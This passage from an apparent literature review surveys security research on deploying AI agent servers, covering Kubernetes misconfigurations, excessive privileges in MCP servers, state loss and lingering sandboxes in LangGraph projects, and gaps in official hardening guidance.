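*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) examines whether projects fix misconfigurations as they mature. The study used three scanning tools to check the charts of 73 projects, each in an early "incubator" version and a finished "stable" one. Some operational faults became less common, but critical security faults often remained or came back.

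Language models may be able to help with the repairs. Given a description of the fault, the best model corrected 89 percent of the faulty files, and adding a program that checked files against Kubernetes' official format raised this to 98.5 percent. A repair counted as correct if the file was valid and the scanners no longer flagged it. That doesn't show that the application still worked, or that a new network policy was narrow enough to stop an attacker.

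Vendors' surveys are weaker evidence, but they suggest that the faults have consequences. Bufalino and colleagues cite a survey by Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, in which 89 percent of 600 IT professionals reported at least one security incident and 40 percent reported security problems related to misconfiguration. Respondents may have differed widely in what they counted as an incident.

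### What MCP servers can use

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined the code of MCP servers for functions that use sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 servers and functions that use system resources in 1,237. Less popular servers often contained a disproportionate share of risky operations.

Many of these functions are legitimate. A search tool, for example, has to use the network. Li and colleagues are more concerned that an MCP server can inherit broad rights from the system it runs on, whether or not its job requires them. A weather tool may then have as much access to the disk as a tool that edits files.

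A count of functions can't distinguish necessary access from excessive access. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) uses a better method, but only for file reads by servers that run as local child processes. Its scanner determines which files each tool should need, looks for code that might return others, and then runs the tool to see whether it does. Because this tests the tool's own code, it can't show whether an operator's container would have blocked the access.

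### LangGraph deployments and the clean-up after an intrusion

The largest study of deployed agent systems, *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026), examines reliability in 433 public projects that use LangGraph and ship a container. It records how each project saves its state and handles restarts, but not which account the container runs under, what secrets it holds or which network rules apply. Its only finding that bears directly on isolation is that 6 percent of the systems put every request into the same thread, so all users of such a system share one conversation. No database policy could separate those users, because the application has merged their data.

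Replacing a compromised container can destroy data, which complicates recovery. Of the 265 systems in the study that needed to keep data between requests, 41.5 percent would lose some of it when the container was replaced, and 37.4 percent would lose some after a restart. An operator who expects to lose users' conversations has a reason to delay replacing the container, which gives the intruder more time.

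Killing the process can also leave sandboxes or other external resources running. Of the 22 systems that created such resources, 14 either never released them or did so only in shutdown code, which doesn't run when somebody kills the process. An intruder's program in such a sandbox could keep running after the worker that started it was gone.

Mastouri and colleagues also installed 12 of the systems and interrupted them. On the two that used LangGraph's production server, the interrupted runs resumed and finished 10 to 221 seconds later. The operator therefore has to cancel suspicious runs as well as replace the worker.

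These figures come from public repositories with at least 10 stars, some of which may be demonstrations that nobody relies on. However, of 16 failures that Mastouri and colleagues predicted from the code, 14 occurred when they ran the software.

### What the official guidance covers

Operators can find plenty of advice, much of it consistent. Eykholt and colleagues recommend unprivileged accounts, kernel-level restrictions, outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and container images without unnecessary tools or secrets. Kubernetes' Restricted standard requires several of these settings, and Langflow gives similar advice to companies with outside customers.

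The guidance covers networks in much less detail than permissions. Bufalino and colleagues counted 30 recommendations on securing the Kubernetes API server and 13 on access permissions in the CIS Kubernetes Benchmark, a widely used checklist, but only two on network policies. One is to use a network plugin that supports policies, and the other is to have policies in every namespace. A policy that permitted every connection would satisfy the second.

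They also reviewed research papers and industry guidance, including the Kubernetes hardening guide from the US agencies NSA and CISA. Only three of the 13 kinds of network fault in their study had appeared in earlier work. Some of the others are subtle. For example, two unrelated programs may carry the same label, so a policy or service meant for one also applies to the other.

Automated tools don't solve this problem, because they often check the same lists. Of the 11 tools Bufalino and colleagues tried, ten detected an application on the host's network, but only four reported missing network policies. An operator could therefore run a scanner, see no network warnings and still have no restrictions on traffic between pods.

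### Why the advice isn't followed

Convenience explains part of the gap. Bufalino and colleagues argue that people who share charts want others to adopt them, so they favour settings that support many uses over restrictive ones. Loose defaults cause no trouble until somebody breaks in, whereas users notice when a strict default stops a tool from connecting. Some of the developers the researchers contacted also classed problems with lateral movement as minor.

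It is also unclear who is responsible for isolation. Langflow leaves it to the operator, and chart maintainers leave network policies to their users. The developers of the IBM-tested assistant relied on the person who tagged the report and on the existing cloud infrastructure, while the developers of the agent-building platform relied on its customers. Each position is defensible, since nobody can secure a deployment they don't control. But an operator who assumes the software's developers have handled isolation will end up without any.

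Vendors may also give operators wrong information. AWS, for example, described an AgentCore mode as completely isolated, although code in it could send data out through DNS. Langflow's frank statement is more useful than AWS's description, even though Langflow's software does less to contain code.

The third cause seems to be that prototypes turn into production systems. Agents were spreading quickly when these studies took place. Mastouri and colleagues cite a survey by LangChain, which sells agent software, in which 57 percent of respondents said they had agents in production. On the agent-building platform in IBM's tests, a prototype could end up in production because a user could publish an experiment without moving it anywhere safer.

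Early choices can be hard to reverse. Dify normally keeps the keys that protect users' stored credentials in its own storage, but it can keep them in Microsoft's Azure Key Vault instead. Operators have to choose before they create the first workspace, because neither system can decrypt what the other has encrypted. An operator who tries the default first and switches later has to enter every credential again. Similarly, turning on Dify's extra protection for sign-in passwords later stops every existing password from working.

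Setting an administrator password before upgrading Langflow doesn't necessarily change an existing account's password, so operators have to prepare the account first or risk being unable to log in.

Careful companies may fix these problems before real users arrive, and public code may make practice look worse than it is. The low rate of missing policies at Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency supports that view. But GitGuardian's test of leaked n8n tokens showed that neglect also occurs on live servers.

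Better defaults would probably help more than further advice. Wikimedia uses a tool that generates network policies from the ports each chart declares, so its developers don't have to write them. Many of these settings are evidently easy to change once someone accepts responsibility for them. Bufalino and colleagues' reports led to fixes in 30 applications, and two of the organisations began making changes within 72 hours. Ruflo's maintainer needed only a day.

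### What remains unmeasured

There seems to be no reliable count of how many deployed agent servers run as root, mount the Docker socket, restrict outgoing connections or keep model keys in environment variables. The surveys cover Kubernetes software in general, the code of MCP servers, or how agents save their state, so using them to estimate figures for agent servers would be guesswork.

Mastouri and colleagues have already identified 433 agent systems and the exact version of each one's code, so researchers could fill part of this gap with little extra work. They could check the same Dockerfiles and Compose files for the container's user, mounts, networks and any built-in passwords. This would show the defaults that projects ship, though operators can override almost all of them.

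Cloud roles are harder to study because the permissions are in customers' private accounts. None of these studies measures how often an agent server's role allows more than its agents use. A cloud provider could compare the permissions it has granted with the ones programs use, and publish the totals without naming customers.

It is also unclear how much each boundary reduces losses in practice. Researchers would need records of intrusions, including failed attacks, from servers with and without the boundary. Companies rarely publish enough detail about even the successful intrusions, and one that stops at a container with no secrets and no network access may never be noticed.
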